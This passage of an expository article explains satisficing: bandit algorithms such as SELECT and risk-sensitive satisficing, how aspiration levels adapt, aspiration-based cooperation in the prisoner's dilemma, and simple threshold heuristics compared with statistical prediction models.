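The first term becomes a problem when there are many similar options. A shop that can charge any price in a range has infinitely many arms. If its profit varies smoothly with the price, some prices will miss the aspiration level by arbitrarily small amounts. The satisficing gap is then zero, and the guarantee is useless.

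Feng and colleagues removed this dependence with an algorithm called SELECT, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. SELECT uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to suggest arms and then checks them against the level. It works in cycles of three steps:

1. Run the ordinary algorithm for a set number of rounds, then draw one of those rounds at random and take the arm played in it as a candidate.
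2. Play the candidate for a set number of rounds to collect evidence.
3. Keep playing the candidate as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty, is at least S. If the estimate falls below S, begin a new cycle with longer first and second steps.

The random draw works because a good algorithm plays good arms increasingly often. A typical algorithm has a standard regret of about √(KT) after T rounds, or √(K/T) per round. After K/g² rounds, where g is the exceeding gap, its average loss per round is about g. Many of the arms it has played are then within g of the best arm and therefore acceptable. Its total loss by then is about √(K × K/g²) = K/g.

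The agent may still draw a bad candidate or reject a good one. But once the cycles are long enough, each has at most a one-in-four chance of ending in a rejection, so each new cycle is at most a quarter as likely to happen as the one before. It adds about twice as much regret if it does happen, so the expected regret from each further cycle is at most about half that from the previous one, and the total is finite. Apart from logarithmic factors, SELECT's satisficing regret is therefore at most of order K divided by the exceeding gap.

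For the four arms and a level of 0.75, the SAT-UCB formula gives 144 and the SELECT formula gives 16. At 0.93, they give about 850 and 57. The SELECT formula gives 400 at 0.99 and 4,000 at 0.999. Both formulas leave out constants, so they show how the losses grow but don't predict their size. A short run limits SELECT's losses, because its satisficing regret is also at most of order √(KT), again apart from logarithmic factors.

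No algorithm can avoid this increase in general. Feng and colleagues proved that for any algorithm and any small exceeding gap g, there is a two-armed problem in which satisficing regret is at least of order 1/g. In an expanded version of the paper, they raised this bound to order K/g for K arms. Roughly, an agent needs about 1/g² plays to detect a difference of size g and loses about g on each play of the wrong arm, so its total loss is about 1/g.

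This is a worst case for a given exceeding gap. The problem is easier if, for instance, every unacceptable arm is far below the level, because the agent can then rule them all out quickly. The expanded paper includes a version of SELECT that rejects clearly bad candidates early. Its satisficing regret is of order K divided by the larger of the two gaps. At a level of 0.93, where the satisficing gap is 0.13, this reduces the figure from 57 to 31.

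*Understanding the Gaps in Satisficing Bandits*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studies problems where it is hard to tell whether any arm is acceptable. It proves that learning is harder when arms lie close to the level, even if the arms are easy to tell apart. With a level of 0.99, for instance, an agent can soon see that the 1.0 arm is better than the 0.8 arm, but it needs far longer to see whether the 1.0 arm is good enough. Until it knows, it can't tell whether to settle or to look for the best arm available. The paper also presents an almost optimal algorithm for such problems.

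### How SELECT performed

In the experiment with four arms, Feng and colleagues ran each algorithm for between 500 and 5,000 rounds and averaged the results of 1,000 repetitions. They compared SELECT with both versions of SAT-UCB and with Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm that plays each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. With a level of 0.93, SELECT and both versions of SAT-UCB had constant satisficing regret, and all three did better than Thompson sampling. SELECT did about as well as SAT-UCB+ and better than SAT-UCB. With a level of 1.5, which no arm could reach, SELECT had roughly the same standard regret as Thompson sampling and less than either version of SAT-UCB.

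In another experiment, the agent had infinitely many options. It chose a number x between 0 and 1 and received an average reward of 1 − 16(x − 0.25)². The aspiration level was 0.3, so any x from about 0.04 to 0.46, over 40% of the range, was good enough. Yet neither version of SAT-UCB had settled after 5,000 rounds, and both kept returning to options just below the level. SELECT settled faster and had less satisficing regret.

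Constant satisficing regret is an average, so an agent may occasionally lose much more. Feng and colleagues show that the probability of a very large loss can fall too slowly for SELECT to count as safe in a technical sense. In their example, the agent loses at least T/14 over T rounds with a probability of at least ¼ exp(−2(log T)²). This lower bound is below 10⁻⁴¹ for 1,000 rounds, so the proof alone gives little reason to worry in practice. Their variant SELECT-LITE lengthens its cycles more gradually and uses wider margins of uncertainty. It makes large losses less likely and keeps average satisficing regret constant.

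### A level that only the best arm meets

At a level of 0.93, only the 1.0 arm satisfies the agent, so it has to find the best arm, just as a maximizer does. It plays the other arms only a limited number of times on average, so its standard regret, the measure a maximizer tries to minimize, is also constant and eventually lower than UCB1's.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, made this point with an algorithm called risk-sensitive satisficing. It gives each arm the value

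nᵢ(Eᵢ − S),

where nᵢ is the number of times the agent has played arm i and Eᵢ is the arm's average reward so far. The agent always plays the arm with the highest value.

Multiplying by the number of plays makes the agent favor less familiar arms when every average is below the level, and more familiar arms when every average is above it. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven plays and another has averaged 0.6 over two. With a level of 0.7, their values are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent tries the less familiar arm. With a level of 0.3, their values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the more familiar arm, although the other has the higher average.

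Each play changes an arm's value by μᵢ − S on average. If an arm is unacceptable, its value drifts down as the agent plays it, until another arm has a higher value. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi set the level halfway between the best and second-best arms, which would be 0.9 in the example with four arms. Only the best arm's value can then keep rising, and they derived a finite limit on the agent's standard regret. They acknowledge that the derivation uses approximations, but the regret in their simulations stayed below the limit. In one simulation, the agent had to distinguish an arm that gave a reward 50.1% of the time from one that did so 49.9% of the time. After a million rounds, it was choosing the better arm almost every time.

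This doesn't contradict the rule that standard regret must grow with log T, because that rule applies to agents with no prior knowledge of the rewards. An agent whose level lies between the two best arms already has valuable information about the rewards. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi describe having such a level as a type of "cheating". *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (Minami, Kono and Takahashi, 2021) compares it to telling students the pass mark before an exam so they can study more efficiently.

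Even with an ideal level, an agent needs a good way to search. In a simulation with 100 arms, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also compared risk-sensitive satisficing with a simpler satisficer that had the same level but chose at random whenever no arm looked acceptable. The simpler agent's standard regret rose rapidly, while that of risk-sensitive satisficing stayed low.

The advantage disappears if the level is too high. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, ran risk-sensitive satisficing on eight arms that paid either 0 or 1, with a fixed level of 1.0. No arm could be expected to reach that level, so the agent never stopped exploring, and its standard regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. (The agent did better when it could lower the level in response to what it observed.)

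Under the formula, when every arm falls short of the level, each play lowers the value of the arm played, and the agent switches to whichever arm now has the highest value. In the long run, it plays each arm in inverse proportion to its shortfall. With the four example arms and a level of 1.5, it would play the best arm only about 35% of the time and lose about 0.19 a round, which is little better than choosing at random. SAT-UCB and SELECT avoid this because they fall back on an ordinary maximizing algorithm.

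### When time is short

With many arms, an agent may run out of time long before it finds the best one. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, argue that it should then aim for an arm that is nearly as good and much easier to find. In their simplest example, K arms have rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a single play reveals an arm's reward exactly. The chance of finding the best arm within t rounds is at most t/K, or 1 in 10,000 with a million arms and a hundred rounds. But an agent that accepts the first arm within ε of 1 needs only about 1/ε rounds on average, however many arms there are.

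Russo and Van Roy represent impatience with a discount factor α, which is less than 1. A loss in round t counts αᵗ times as much as the same loss at the start, so a loss of 1 in every round adds up to 1/(1 − α). If the number of arms is infinite, some untried arm is always better than all the arms the agent has tried. Thompson sampling therefore tries a new arm every round, even after it finds a good one. It loses 0.5 a round on average, for a discounted total of 1/(2(1 − α)).

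An agent that settles loses about 0.5 a round for 1/ε rounds while it searches, and about ε/2 a round after that. Its total discounted loss is roughly

1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − α)).

This loss is smallest when ε = √(1 − α), where it equals 1/√(1 − α), the same as Russo and Van Roy's upper limit. For α = 0.99, the agent should accept the first arm that yields at least 0.9. It then loses about 10, compared with about 50 for Thompson sampling. For α = 0.9999, it should wait for an arm that yields at least 0.99, and it loses about 100, compared with about 5,000 for Thompson sampling. As with the reservation value, the best level depends on how much the agent loses by continuing to search.

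Russo and Van Roy also measure how much the agent has to learn. The agent needs about 20 bits of information to identify the best of a million equally promising arms, and more as the number of arms grows. It needs only about 4.7 bits to identify the first arm that pays at least 0.9, even if the number of arms is infinite.

Their example is unusually favorable to settling because Thompson sampling gains nothing from the good arms it finds. The agent also knows that rewards go up to 1, so it can choose a level that is close to the best and still realizable. In the more general version of their theory, the level is a fixed distance D below the best arm. Unlike Michel and colleagues, they define satisficing regret so that rewards above the level count in the agent's favor. Standard regret is then exactly satisficing regret plus D/(1 − α), which is the loss from aiming below the best arm.

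### When the arms change

So far the arms' average rewards have stayed the same, but they can change when customers' tastes shift or competitors change their prices. An agent that relies on all its past experience can be slow to notice. Suppose its level is 0.75 and it has played an arm that averages 0.8 for 9,000 rounds when the arm's average drops to 0.6. The agent's overall average won't fall below 0.75 until it has played the arm about 3,000 more times, and those plays fall short of the level by 0.15 on average.

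In *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) divide the T rounds into L periods. Within each period, the average rewards are constant and at least one arm's average exceeds the level. An agent that knew when each period began could start afresh each time, and its satisficing regret would be of order L. Without that knowledge, the best achievable regret is of order L log T, so even a single change at an unknown time makes regret grow with the length of the run.

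The proof uses two arms, one above the level by Δ and the other below it by Δ, which swap at unknown times. To catch a swap quickly, an agent has to react to a short run of poor rewards. But a good arm also produces such runs by chance, and an agent that plays for long enough will see many of them. If the arms never changed, these runs would matter less over time, because a good arm's average becomes more reliable with every play. But here the arms can change, so old rewards don't show that an arm is still good. To avoid repeated false alarms, the agent has to wait for about (log T)/Δ² recent plays before it abandons an arm, and if the arm has become worse, each of those plays falls short of the level by Δ.

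Zhang and colleagues' algorithm achieves this rate. It tries the arms in turn until recent rewards show with high confidence that one of them exceeds the level, and then plays that arm. As it does so, it averages the arm's rewards over the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on plays. If any of these averages is low enough to show that the arm now falls below the level, the algorithm goes back to trying all the arms.

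The extra regret is small compared with that of an agent that tries to play whichever arm is currently best. That agent's regret is of order √(LT) for L periods and T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For two periods and a million rounds, √(LT) is about 1,400, while L log T is about 28.

Constant satisficing regret is still possible if one arm exceeds the level throughout and no acceptable arm ever becomes unacceptable, even if other arms improve any number of times. Under these conditions, Michel and colleagues' simple algorithm keeps satisficing regret below a bound that does not depend on the number of rounds or changes.

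## How can an agent set its level without knowing what is possible?

An agent that can't calculate the best aspiration level can start with a guess and correct it as results come in. Simon proposed in 1955 that the level should rise when the agent finds acceptable options easily and fall when it has trouble finding them. He called this "a vague principle", but expected it to help in two ways. If no option meets the level, repeated failure lowers it until one does. If many options meet it, easy success raises it until only a few do, so the choice depends less on which option the agent sees first.

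An agent can also respond to failure by examining more options. Simon thought agents would differ in how they combined the two responses, and that the more persistent ones would rely more on widening their search. He suggested that a house seller who doesn't know what offers to expect should start with quite a high price, watch the offers and gradually adjust the price until an offer meets it.

### A simple update rule

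A common choice in models later than Simon's is to move the level part of the way toward the agent's latest result:

new level = old level + a × (latest result − old level).

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the level adjusts. With a = 0.5, the level moves halfway to the latest result, and with a = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way. The agent doesn't need to know how many options there are or how good they might be.

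Suppose an office worker eats lunch every day at one of three restaurants, whose meals are worth 4, 6 and 9 to her. She doesn't know these values in advance. If a meal meets her aspiration level, she goes back to the same restaurant the next day. Otherwise, she tries the next one on the street. With a = 0.5, her first five days depend on her starting level as follows.

| Day | Level (high start) | Meal | Level (low start) | Meal |
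|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4, not good enough | 2 | 4, good enough |
| 2 | 8 | 6, not good enough | 3 | 4, good enough |
| 3 | 7 | 9, good enough | 3.5 | 4, good enough |
| 4 | 8 | 9, good enough | 3.75 | 4, good enough |
| 5 | 8.5 | 9, good enough | 3.875 | 4, good enough |

With the high start, she finds the best restaurant on the third day and stays there, but with the low start she never leaves the worst one. Her level rises toward 4, the result she gets there, but it would have to pass 4 to make her look elsewhere, and it can't. All three restaurants remain acceptable, so Simon's second benefit doesn't appear.

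Other people's results can provide that push. Artinger and colleagues describe Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 theory of the firm, in which a company's aspiration level depends on its own recent results, its past aspiration levels and the recent results of other firms. A company that earns a steady 4% may be content until it learns that its competitors earn 9%.

The speed of adjustment matters too. If the office worker starts at 12 with a = 0.9, her first meal lowers her level to 4.8, and the next day she settles too early, for the restaurant worth 6. With a = 0.1, she goes around the street almost three times and rejects the best restaurant twice because her level is still above 9. She settles there only on the ninth day, so the slower adjustment means several more days of poor lunches.

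Slow adjustment also protects her against bad luck. Suppose she starts at 12 and the best restaurant serves her a meal worth only 3 on her first visit. With a = 0.5, her level drops from 7 to 5. She rejects the first restaurant again, which lowers her level to 4.5, and then settles on the second. She never returns to the best one to find out that the bad meal was a fluke. With a = 0.1, her level is still just under 9 when she comes back to the best restaurant on the sixth day, and this time she stays.

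Learning from experience does not correct early errors that lead an agent to avoid an option, because the agent then collects no further evidence about it (Wall, 2021, *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*). This problem is known as the hot-stove effect.

### Car dealers and taxi drivers

Used-car dealers set prices much as Simon suggested. In a 2016 study of the online market, Artinger and Gigerenzer found that nearly all dealers started with a high price, held it for a fixed time and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. The asking price is the dealer's aspiration level for an offer. It only goes down, so a dealer who starts too low can't correct the mistake on that car.

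This practice explains what the researchers call the "cheap twin paradox". Two almost identical cars at the same dealership can have different prices because one has been there longer and has already had its price cut.

Dealers cut prices sooner in densely populated areas and where there were more dealerships. Artinger and colleagues explain that a dealer in such an area can tell more quickly that a car is unlikely to sell at its current price. If ten possible buyers a week see a car in a city and two see one in a small town, the city dealer learns as much in one week as the small-town dealer does in five. Waiting a fixed number of days may therefore be a simple way to gather enough evidence. The pattern suggests that dealers' habits suit their local markets, but it doesn't prove that their waiting times are the most profitable.

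Taxi drivers also seem to use aspiration levels, but they don't adjust them during the day. In 1997, Colin Camerer and colleagues suggested that drivers go home once they have earned a target income. A driver with a target of $200 works ten hours on a day that brings in $20 an hour, but only five when it brings in $40. This looks like a mistake only if the driver can predict that the higher pay will continue.

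Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs found in 2020 that drivers' hourly earnings were barely predictable. Two rules, stopping after a fixed number of hours and stopping after earning a fixed amount, best predicted when the vast majority of drivers ended their shifts. The researchers suspect that drivers choose these levels from experience, to get a reasonable balance of income and leisure, but they call this speculation. If so, drivers adjust their levels over months or years and then keep them fixed from day to day.

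### Several goals that can't be traded off

An agent with several goals has to decide which of its aspiration levels to adjust. The German economist Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann addressed this problem in 1962 with aspiration adaptation theory, which Selten developed further in 1998. In this theory, each goal has an ascending series of possible levels, and the agent ranks the goals by priority, though the ranking can change during the search. After examining an option, the agent lowers a level that the option fails to meet or raises one that it meets. When the agent can't raise any level further, it chooses the option that meets them all.

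Suppose a job seeker has three offers and cares about salary and commuting time.

| Job | Salary | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | $72,000 | 50 minutes |
| B | $66,000 | 30 minutes |
| C | $70,000 | 40 minutes |

She adjusts her levels in steps of $5,000 and 10 minutes, starting from $60,000 and 60 minutes, which all three jobs meet. If she alternates between the two goals, she first asks for $65,000, then 50 minutes, then $70,000, which rules out B, and then 40 minutes, which rules out A. She can't ask for more on either goal without ruling out C, so she takes it. If she instead lowers her commute limit as far as she can before raising her salary level, she takes B.

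Her choice therefore depends on the order in which she raises her levels. It also depends on the size of the steps. Job A pays $2,000 more than job C, but on her ladder both count as $70,000.

Some evidence suggests that people use separate levels even for trivial choices. Artinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe, who tracked people's eye movements as they chose among familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate aspiration level for each attribute predicted the data much better than one in which people maximized utility. When people found a package that met all their levels, they checked it a little further and then stopped searching. But the model kept the levels fixed, so the experiment supports the claim that people use several levels, but not Selten's account of how those levels change.

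### Managers who adjust their standards

Wall simulated what happens when several people in one organization adjust their aspiration levels. Each simulated firm makes 12 yes-or-no decisions, three for each of its four managers. Every decision contributes a random amount to the firm's performance, and this amount can depend on other decisions. Each manager tries to improve the part of performance that comes from their own decisions, because it determines their pay.

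In each period, a satisficing manager looks at alternatives one at a time, beginning with those that change only one decision. The manager takes the first one that seems to improve on the current arrangement by at least the aspiration level. This level starts at zero, so at first any change that doesn't make things worse is good enough. It then moves halfway toward the latest actual change in performance, as in the update rule with a = 0.5. Managers also adjust how many alternatives they will examine, starting with two. They judge alternatives with some error and assume their colleagues won't change anything.

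Wall compared these managers with "hill climbers", who examine a fixed number of alternatives and take the best one if it seems to be any improvement. One group of hill climbers examined two of the seven possible alternatives per period, and the other examined six. Wall also varied complexity by letting from zero to five of the other managers' decisions affect each decision. Wall ran each combination of search method and complexity 2,500 times, for 250 periods each time.

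| | Satisficers | Hill climbers, two alternatives | Hill climbers, six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managers independent** | | | |
| Final performance, as a share of the best possible | 99.3% | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Runs that ended at the best solution | 60.0% | 15.3% | 66.6% |
| **Three outside decisions affect each decision** | | | |
| Final performance, as a share of the best possible | 85.5% | 89.0% | 75.2% |
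| Runs that ended at the best solution | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Periods in which the firm changed something | 59.8% | 10.9% | 83.5% |

When the managers were independent, satisficing worked almost as well as the widest search. Aspiration levels rose at first, because early improvements were large, and then fell to about zero. The number of alternatives managers were willing to examine grew to nearly six and stayed there. Many managers had already found the best solution but had no way to know this, so they kept looking for improvements that didn't exist.

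When the managers depended on each other, a change that helped one could hurt another, who then responded with another change. These unexpected losses pushed some aspiration levels below zero. For example, if a manager's level is zero and performance drops by 0.10, the new level is −0.05, and the manager will accept a change that makes performance slightly worse. With five outside decisions affecting each decision, satisficing firms changed something in about 83% of periods. Their final performance was about 25 percentage points lower than in the simplest case, compared with a drop of about 8.5 points for the narrow hill climbers and 34 for the wide ones.

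The changing aspiration levels are probably not the main cause of this instability, because the wide hill climbers had a fixed level of zero and did even worse. Their result fits Wall's explanation that managers who consider more alternatives and bigger changes disrupt each other more. Wall used only one starting level and one speed of adjustment, so it is unclear whether slower adjustment would have made the satisficing firms more stable.

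### When two agents adapt to each other

Adapting to each other doesn't always make agents worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of the conflict between private and common interest, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In this example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 4. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so two players who each maximize their payoff in a single round both defect and get 2 instead of 3.

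Now suppose they play many rounds. Each player repeats their last action if its payoff met their aspiration level, and switches to the other action if it fell short. Each then uses the update rule to move their level toward that payoff. The players don't need to know the payoff table or even that another player exists.

If both levels start at 1.5, two players who begin by defecting are satisfied with 2 and defect forever. As with the office worker in the worst restaurant, their levels rise toward 2 but never above it. If only one player cooperates at first and the levels adjust slowly, that player gets 1 and switches to defecting, and both are then stuck at 2. Low levels still allow cooperation, since two players who both cooperate in the first round are satisfied with 3 and continue.

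When both players' levels are between 2 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both. Mutual defection satisfies neither, and a player who cooperates alone is dissatisfied with 1. If both levels start higher, say at 5, no outcome is good enough at first, so the players keep switching and their levels fall. Once the levels are between 2 and 3, the players can settle only on mutual cooperation.

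They must reach it before their levels fall too far, so the speed of adjustment matters too. Suppose both levels start at 5, and one agent begins by cooperating while the other defects. With a = 0.1, they settle on mutual cooperation in round 16. With a = 0.9, their levels swing up and down with each payoff, and by round 3 they are in an endless cycle: both defect, one cooperates alone, both defect again, and then the other cooperates alone. Each averages 2.25 a round.

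Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters tested this rule in *Satisficing and Learning Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2001). Chu and van Vliet report the results in a university lecture, *Multi-agent learning Satisficing strategies* (2011). In 5,000 games with randomly chosen settings, 74% ended in mutual cooperation, 25% in the cycle just described and 1% in mutual defection. Players reached mutual cooperation 81.6% of the time when they began with the same action and 66.7% of the time when they began with different actions.

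Cooperation was more likely with high starting levels, slow adjustment, similar first actions and a large difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A larger difference widens the range of levels in which only cooperation satisfies both players, so the levels take longer to fall through it. Tillett's *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists the same conditions but describes the learning rate as "high". This rate is probably the weight on the old level, so a high rate would mean slow adjustment.

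Under these favorable conditions, Stimpson, Goodrich and Walters found mutual cooperation in all 5,000 games. Chu and van Vliet repeated the experiment and got 94.1%, which rose only to 94.8% when they allowed up to 100,000 rounds. Too few rounds explains little of the difference, but some details of the settings may have differed. Cooperation is very likely in these games, but the experiments don't show that it is certain.

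### Cooperation without a high start

High starting levels matter less if the levels sometimes change by chance. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied players who usually update their levels from experience but occasionally have a "tremble", a random change in the level. A dissatisfied player may switch actions, with a probability that depends on how far the payoff fell short. Karandikar and colleagues proved that wherever the levels start, both players eventually cooperate most of the time if the levels adjust slowly enough and trembles are rare enough.

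Trembles help because they can move players who have settled for too little. Suppose both players defect and have levels of 2. An upward tremble makes one of them dissatisfied, so that player may try cooperating. The other player then gets 4, which raises that player's level above 2 as well. Mutual defection no longer satisfies either player, so they keep switching until they reach an outcome that does. Trembles can also interrupt mutual cooperation, but slow adjustment tends to keep both levels above 2 for a while, so the players usually return to cooperating. An occasional upward tremble would also help the office worker by prompting her to try another restaurant.

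A player can also gain an advantage over the other by adjusting slowly. Napel (2002) found this for the same kind of players in a simplified bargaining game, in which one proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses.

### Other kinds of partner

Players who follow this rule cooperate with each other partly because both adjust their levels. If a player's partner always defects, these payoffs give the player 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. The player's level falls until 2 is good enough, and then the player defects too. A selfish partner can therefore exploit the player only for a limited time.

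The rule does less well against tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. In an example by Chu and van Vliet, the adaptive player starts with a level of 4 and a = 0.5, and both players cooperate in the first round. The payoff of 3 isn't good enough, so the adaptive player defects and gets 4, defects again and gets 2, then cooperates and gets 1. It repeats these three steps indefinitely, for an average payoff of about 2.3. With a starting level of 3 or lower, it would have kept cooperating and received 3 every time. A high starting level can therefore make an adaptive player abandon cooperation with tit for tat, even though it helps two adaptive players find cooperation.

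Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the approach to games with more players and more actions. Each player divides some resources between a group goal and a private one, and a dissatisfied player picks a new action at random. Chu and van Vliet report that the average reward falls as the group grows, even when levels start high and adjust slowly. In the largest groups, with six actions per player, it drops to about halfway between what players get when everyone contributes fully and what they get when nobody contributes. Play settles only when everyone is satisfied at the same time, which takes longer in a large group. The players' levels keep falling in the meantime, so they often settle on an outcome they would have rejected earlier.

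## When does a good-enough rule match or beat an attempt to optimize?

How much an agent loses by settling for "good enough" depends on its environment. Simon argued this in his 1956 article with an imaginary organism that needs only enough food to survive. It lives in a maze where a few of the branching points hold food, and it can see a short distance ahead. It wanders until it sees food, then walks straight there and eats, without ever comparing meals or planning beyond the next one.

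Let p be the share of points that hold food, d the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves ahead the organism can see, and H the number of moves it can make between meals. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view. The organism needs v moves to reach food it has seen, so it has to see some within H − v moves. If food lies at random points, its chance of starving before the next meal is

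(1 − p)^[(H − v) × dᵛ].

Simon turned the model into a short story, reprinted in his memoir, *Models of My Life*. A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle with countless rooms, a few of which contain a table set with food. Each room has four or five doors leading on and takes ten minutes to cross. Hugo can see five or six rooms ahead through the glass, and he usually spots a table within an hour or two.

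With four doors and a view five rooms deep, each move brings 4⁵ = 1,024 new rooms into view. If one room in 10,000 has a table, Hugo will spot one after about ten rooms, or 100 minutes, which fits the story. Suppose he can cross 100 rooms without eating.

| Castle and diner | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|
| As described | about 1 in 17,000 |
| Hugo refuses three tables out of four, however hungry he is | 9% |
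| Tables are ten times rarer | 38% |
| Hugo sees only three rooms ahead | 54% |

Hugo spends about three hours a day looking for food and has ten hours left over for wandering and daydreaming. A map of every table would save him at most those three hours, so he loses little by having low ambition. If tables were ten times rarer, the same map might save his life. Even when Hugo develops a taste for French bread and ripe olives, he at first has enough spare time for the longer searches.

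*The Advantage of Foraging Myopically* (2018) studies a forager that sometimes fails to eat food it finds. It can live much longer than a forager that always eats, which often eats again soon after a meal and so wastes food it will need later. A forager that could plan its meals might do better than both.

### Risk, uncertainty and intractability

Artinger and colleagues sort decisions by what the agent can know. Under risk, the agent knows all its options, all their possible outcomes and the probabilities, as in a lottery with published odds. Under uncertainty, it can't list everything that might happen. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of planning a picnic. A problem is intractable if it is fully defined but no person or machine can find the best option, as in chess, which has about 10¹²⁰ possible games. (If the agent knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities,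 Artinger and colleagues call the situation ambiguous.)

One argument is that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing under risk, because the agent could have calculated the best choice. The main exception is costly search, where the best policy often includes an aspiration level. Under uncertainty or intractability, no type of rule is best in general, and satisficing can do better than optimizing. An optimizer in these situations has to simplify the problem before solving it, so its answer is best only for the simplified version.

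A choice can quickly become intractable, as in an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues that Artinger and colleagues describe. Participants paid for information about products before choosing one. With three products and one attribute each, an index like Weitzman's gives the best order of search. With eight products and nine attributes each, the researchers could not compute the best policy. Participants in the harder version behaved as if they looked one step ahead. They checked whichever attribute seemed likely to bring the largest gain for its cost, and stopped when no single check seemed worth paying for.

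A huge number of possibilities doesn't always make a problem intractable, though. Software can find the shortest round trip through 50 cities in a moment, even though there are more than 10⁶² possible routes, because it can rule out most of them without examining them. Artinger and colleagues cite this problem and suggest always going to the nearest unvisited city, but that rule usually gives a noticeably longer trip. A better algorithm can therefore change whether a good-enough rule is the best available.

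### Threshold rules against statistical models

Most of the tests that Artinger and colleagues cite for uncertainty are about predictions. An agent using the rules in these tests considers one piece of evidence at a time and stops once something passes a threshold, which Artinger and colleagues treat as an aspiration level. This is a looser sense of satisficing than in Simon's house-seller example, because the agent still wants the most accurate prediction it can get and settles for less only in the amount of evidence it uses.

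Marketing managers often use a good-enough rule, called the hiatus heuristic, to guess which customers will come back. If a customer has bought something within a set number of days, the manager expects another purchase, and otherwise assumes the customer is gone. In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim used purchasing data from three industries to compare this rule with the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates from past purchases how often customers buy and when they leave for good. The managers' rule predicted new purchases at least as well as the model, although the researchers had set out to show that the model was better.

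Artinger, Gigerenzer and others followed this up in 2018 with 60 data sets from many fields. The hiatus heuristic was the best single method for predicting whether an event would happen again. It beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Both of those methods could also use how often the event had happened before and any other information in the data.

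Aikman and colleagues developed a rule for the Bank of England that uses three measures to identify banks at risk of default. The first is the leverage ratio, which is roughly a bank's capital as a share of its assets. If the ratio is below 4.1%, the rule classifies the bank as vulnerable without using the other two measures. Otherwise it uses the market-based capital ratio, which can also be enough to classify the bank as vulnerable. If neither ratio does so, the rule uses the third measure.

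Since the rule can flag a bank as vulnerable at any step, it misses few vulnerable banks but raises more false alarms. When Aikman and colleagues estimated the rule from data, it identified vulnerable banks better than a logistic regression did. It did better still when experts chose the measures and their order, and only the thresholds came from statistics.

A third rule, delta-inference, compares two options. Suppose a buyer wants to predict which of two houses will sell for more. She starts with the attribute that has been the best guide in the past, say floor area. If the houses differ by more than a threshold Δ, she picks the larger one and stops; otherwise, she moves on to the next attribute. With Δ set at 10 square meters, she would choose a house of 120 square meters over one of 105, but she would check the next attribute before choosing between 120 and 115.

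Luan, Gigerenzer and their coauthors tested delta-inference on 20 data sets and found that it predicted new cases better than linear regression and random forests. This was true both when they tuned its threshold, Δ, to past data and when they used a single robust value throughout. An agent using this rule therefore doesn't need to find the exact threshold, though a wildly wrong one could still make its predictions worse.

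### How a cruder rule can predict better

In an older comparison, also on 20 data sets, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested multiple regression against take-the-best, which works like delta-inference with Δ set to zero. Regression was more accurate on the cases used to fit it, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones because the regression had partly fitted chance patterns in the sample.

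Statisticians describe this by splitting a method's average squared error into parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the method's predictions are off on average over many possible samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A method that estimates more quantities from the data can often reduce its bias, but each estimate can also add error that depends on the particular sample.

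Suppose two bakeries sell 48 and 52 loaves a day on average, and each bakery's daily sales have a standard deviation of 10. The owner doesn't know these averages and wants to forecast each bakery's sales. She can average each bakery's sales separately or use one average for both. The single average has a bias of 2 loaves for each bakery, however much data she collects, so its squared bias is 4. But it draws on twice as many observations, which halves its variance.

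| Days of data | Error of one shared average | Error of separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 20 |
| 20 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 1 |

Both columns leave out the noise, which is the same for each method. The shared average is known to be wrong, but it gives better forecasts for the first 12 days. After that, the owner has enough data to treat the shops separately.

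Optimizing can require a lot of data before it beats a simple rule. Artinger and colleagues describe a comparison between the standard method for choosing an optimal investment portfolio and dividing the money equally. For 25 assets, the optimal method has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, and it would need about 250 years of stock prices to beat equal division. For 50 assets, it would need about 500 years. Harry Markowitz, who developed the optimal method, divided his own retirement savings equally. Equal division isn't satisficing, because it has no aspiration level, but like satisficing, it requires very little estimation.

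A simple rule may also have no more bias than a complex one. Suppose a model predicts a repeat purchase by adding up three signs, each counted as +1 or −1, with weights of 5, 2 and 1. Even if the first sign is positive and the other two are negative, the total is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, which is positive. The other two can never outweigh the first, so a rule that uses only the first sign always makes the same prediction, and it has fewer weights to get wrong. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the other two signs together could outweigh the first, and ignoring them would cause mistakes.

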